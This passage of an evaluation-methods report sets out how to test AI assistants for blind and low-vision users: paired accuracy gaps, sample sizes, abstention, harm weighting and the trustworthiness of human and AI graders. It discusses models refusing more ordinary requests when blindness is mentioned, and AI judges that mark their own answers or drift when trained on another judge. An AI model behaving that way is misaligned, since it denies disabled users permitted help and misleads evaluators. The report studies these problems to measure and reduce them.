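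Real photos matter here, since one model that read artificial images of braille almost perfectly failed on nearly all real ones.

Zhang and colleagues have already built most of the test for typed braille. If braille readers typed some of the questions, the test would also include the typing mistakes people make.

### Calculating the accuracy gap

With paired results, the accuracy gap is

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

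where *n* is the number of pairs, *b* is the number that the model got right only in the sighted user's form, and *c* is the number it got right only in the blind user's form.

In an invented example, a model tries to identify 200 products, each from one photo taken by a sighted person and one taken by a blind person. It gets both photos right for 150 products, only the sighted person's for 30, only the blind person's for 10, and neither for 10. The gap in accuracy is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard check on whether such a gap could be due to chance, uses only the 40 products where the results differ. If the photographer made no difference, those 40 should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would be rare.

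Averaging gaps across different tasks requires a choice of weights. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their five question sets equal weight, so each of the 30 competition mathematics problems counts 50 times as much as each of the 1,500 HotpotQA questions. Their average drop for Claude Opus 4.8 reading Grade 1 braille is 3.5 points, but it would be 1.8 if every question counted equally. Both figures are valid, but a braille reader who never does competition mathematics would learn more from the separate results for each set.

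### How many requests a test needs

Refusals are uncommon, so small tests can easily miss a difference. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests that mention blindness and 2% of those that don't. The usual formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Here,

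*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.0009 ≈ 585.

With 50 requests per group, a tester would expect two or three refusals in one group and one in the other, a difference too small to prove anything. Distinguishing a 3% refusal rate from a 2% rate would take about 3,800 requests per group.

Pairing each request that mentions blindness with the same request without the mention can reduce the number needed. If mentioning blindness added refusals but never removed any, about 260 pairs would be enough. If refusals in the two versions were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number.

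These figures assume that the requests are really different from each other. Upadhyay and colleagues compared 65,000 pairs of answers, but these came from only 500 questions, each used 130 times. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and the study measured this similarity at 0.45 on a scale where 1 would mean that repeats add nothing. By the standard correction, the 65,000 pairs carry about as much information as

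65,000 / (1 + 129 × 0.45) ≈ 1,100

independent ones. Upadhyay and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics. A developer who reworded 20 requests 30 times each and counted 600 would be fooled by the total.

The choice of requests matters as much as the number. The same study also tested commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but only on prompts that had already produced large effects in the open models. Testing only those prompts can show that the problem exists in commercial models, but not how common it is.

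### When the more accurate model is less safe

Accuracy treats "I can't read this label" and a wrong dose as the same failure. To tell them apart, a test should also report errors among the questions that the model answered:

error among answered = (1 − *a* − *c*) / (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of questions on which the model abstained and *c* is the share it got right.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 questions about labels that a person could read from the photo:

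| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 780 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| Error among answered | 10% | 2.5% |

Model A would rank higher on accuracy, but it gives five times as many wrong answers as Model B. B is much safer for medicines, though many people would rather have A's extra 120 correct answers for soup.

B's advantage may come from abstaining more often, and A's developer could set A to do the same. Suppose A can rate its own confidence, and withholding its 200 least confident answers would remove 85 of its 100 errors. It would then make 15 errors in 800 answers, or 1.9%, and beat B at the same rate of abstention. Testers should therefore compare models at several matching abstention rates, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. Questions that can't be answered from the photo need a separate score, since abstaining is the only correct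 response.

### Weighting errors by stakes and notice

Even the error rate among answered questions counts a wrong soup flavour the same as a wrong dose. A better measure of risk multiplies three things for each kind of task and adds up the results:

expected harm = errors × harm of an unnoticed error × chance that the user does not notice.

The numbers in this example are all invented. The harm column uses a wrong soup flavour as the unit.

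| Task | Errors per 1,000 answers | Harm if unnoticed | Blind user misses it | Sighted user misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup flavour | 30 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Cooking time | 15 | 3 | 80% | 20% |
| Medicine dose | 1 | 500 | 50% | 10% |

Total expected harm is 313 units for blind users and 62 for sighted users, although both got the same answers. The single dose error accounts for 80% of the blind users' total. Eliminating every soup error would cut the error rate by almost two-thirds but reduce blind users' expected harm by only 9%.

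Blind and low-vision people should help set the harm values, and testers should show how the result changes with different values. For example, they should report whether doubling the weight of a dose error changes which model comes out safer.

Researchers would need an experiment to measure how likely people are to notice an assistant's errors. They could give blind and sighted people the same products, including dummy medicine bottles, and the same assistant answers, some of them wrong. Participants would then carry out a task, such as choosing a bottle, using their normal checks. The researchers would count the errors that people acted on. Because the researchers would know about errors that participants missed, the experiment would also help explain why reported harm per use looked no higher for blind users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey.

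Testers should keep the model's own wording in the answers, because research cited in *CANVAS* reports that blind users place too much trust in captions that sound certain.

### Who should judge the answers

A blind participant can judge whether an answer was useful but often can't confirm that it was true. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) handled this by having users rate their satisfaction and trust while researchers scored accuracy. It also noted that there was no standard method for evaluating descriptions of visual content.

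Blind and low-vision people do not all want the same thing. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, asked four blind and low-vision people to choose between 400 pairs of audio descriptions, which tell a listener what a lecturer's slides show. Some pairs differed in only one respect, such as length, and the four agreed on 70.4% of those. They agreed on 52.8% of the pairs of ordinary AI descriptions, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

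Two AI judges predicted the choices of the blind raters about as well as the other raters did:

| Judge | Average agreement with a blind or low-vision rater |
|---|---|
| The other three raters | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 67.4% |

The main lesson is that four human raters are too few, though the result also seems like a good reason to replace them with models. All four raters agreed on 57 pairs, and on those pairs every scoring method that used an AI judge matched them more than 87% of the time. The other pairs may have been too close to call, or the raters may have had different tastes.

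The raters' choices differed most from the rules on length. Psychias and Gao built an AI grader around 45 rules, drawn partly from professional guidelines that favour short descriptions. On pairs that differed in length, the grader matched the raters' choices only 16.5% of the time, because the raters usually preferred the longer description. It matched them 89.1% of the time on pairs that tested whether a description explained what the lecturer meant by phrases such as "this term".

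Sighted raters may miss blind and low-vision users' preference for longer descriptions. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), 16 blind and low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles. The two groups' ratings were correlated on every question, which is encouraging for researchers who can recruit only a few blind people. But only the blind and low-vision raters tended to rate longer descriptions higher.

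Both results seem to contradict users' complaints that Be My AI talks too much, probably because the raters and the users were doing different things. The lecture raters heard each description on its own, so a long one never covered the lecturer's voice. The Wikipedia raters were not waiting for a particular fact, such as a cooking time. A test of an assistant should ask people to find something out and record how long it takes them.

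### Sighted people standing in for blind people

Some researchers ask sighted people to imagine what a blind person would want. Kim and colleagues had pairs of sighted people decide whether a blind person might plausibly make a given request, and the two agreed only 62% of the time. For the later scoring of answers, the researchers accepted that sighted people cannot judge a blind person's experience, so they sensibly replaced questions about fear with ones that anyone can check against a picture, such as whether a direction or distance was right.

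Blindfolded volunteers are a poor substitute for blind participants because they lack practice at doing things without sight. Yet *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) found that only 16 of the 85 papers it checked had tested their system with even one visually impaired participant. Another paper had tested its system with 20 sighted people, all blindfolded.

Recruiting blind participants is slow but possible. Zandi and colleagues describe a navigation study in which Bai and colleagues tested 20 visually impaired people, without blindfolds, under a plan that a federation of disabled people had approved.

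### How far to trust a model as a grader

AI graders can mark thousands of answers, and they sometimes agree closely with people. *AccessEval* (2025) compares models' answers to questions with and without a mention of disability. Three AI graders in the study had agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.87 with human ratings, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

But an AI grader can also miss a whole category of harm. For *Harm is not Universal* (2026), Xu, Thieme and colleagues collected 1,200 AI-generated pictures of blind and low-vision people. Existing safety detectors flagged none of them. Disability experts, who were researchers with long experience of working with disabled people, judged 32.2% harmful, for reasons such as mechanical-looking eyes or blindfolds worn during everyday activities. Giving the detectors written guidelines was not enough to fix this. The experts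 agreed with each other less about these pictures (0.65) than about pictures of people with dwarfism (0.97). The study concerns generated pictures, not answers to blind users, but a grader could also miss answers that are patronising or that assume the user can see.

Graders can also be inconsistent. When Psychias and Gao reversed the order of each pair of descriptions, an AI judge changed its choice for 14.7% of pairs. Testers should present each pair in both orders and discard or flag those where the choice changes.

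A grader that sees only text also cannot check a description against the picture. In the study by Panda and colleagues, the AI judge compared two descriptions without seeing the picture, so it could detect that mentioning a disability had changed a description, but not whether either version was accurate.

Training a model on an AI judge's preferences makes AI judges less useful for testing it. Psychias and Gao trained small models on preferences that mostly came from one AI judge. One model's average mark from a grader based on a different AI then rose from 5.37 to 6.32 out of 10. But direct comparisons of the old and new versions found no clear improvement, and simple automatic checks showed that the new version broke more of the rules.

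Sighted people could reasonably check facts, while blind and low-vision people carry out tasks and judge usefulness, and models mark the rest. Before relying on the models, testers should compare the models' marks with people's on a sample of each kind of error, because high average agreement could hide a failure on length like the one in the lecture study.

### Disability audits and system cards

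Some audits with "disability" in the title measure something other than how well models serve disabled users. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible. The main score, the share of nine disability categories that an answer covered, ranged from 43.5% for a small Qwen model to 63.8% for GPT-4.1.

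In this audit, 74% to 94% of answers covered vision, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 34% for speech impairments. An employer who asks for advice is therefore likely to hear about screen readers but may hear nothing about colleagues who have difficulty speaking.

None of this shows how well the models serve blind people. The audit used no photos or braille, included no screen-reader users, and did not check whether the advice was correct. An answer could get full marks for depth by listing screen readers, braille devices, tactile maps and high-contrast displays. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, tied for the best coverage of vision and beat GPT-4.1, which suggests the score depends more on what a model lists than on how capable it is. GPT-4.1 was also a judge, so it marked its own answers. A second AI judge agreed with it fairly well, at 0.71 for coverage and 0.63 for depth, but two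 models can share a bias.

*AccessEval* comes closer to a paired test because it matches each neutral question with versions that mention a disability. However, mentioning a disability can change the correct answer. Advice on teaching a class should differ if some pupils are blind, so a difference between the replies is not necessarily unfair.

AI companies could report paired results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at its release. The refusal rates in OpenAI's 2023 card do not cover requests for ordinary descriptions. An average score on clear pictures would not reveal problems with flawed ones.

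A more useful card would report accuracy for clear and flawed photos of the same objects, with wrong answers and abstentions in separate columns. It would also report refusal rates with and without a mention of blindness, and scores for the same questions in print and both grades of braille. Most of this needs no new technology, and the braille questions and many of the flawed photos are already public. The main expense would be paying enough blind and low-vision people to find out which errors they would catch.
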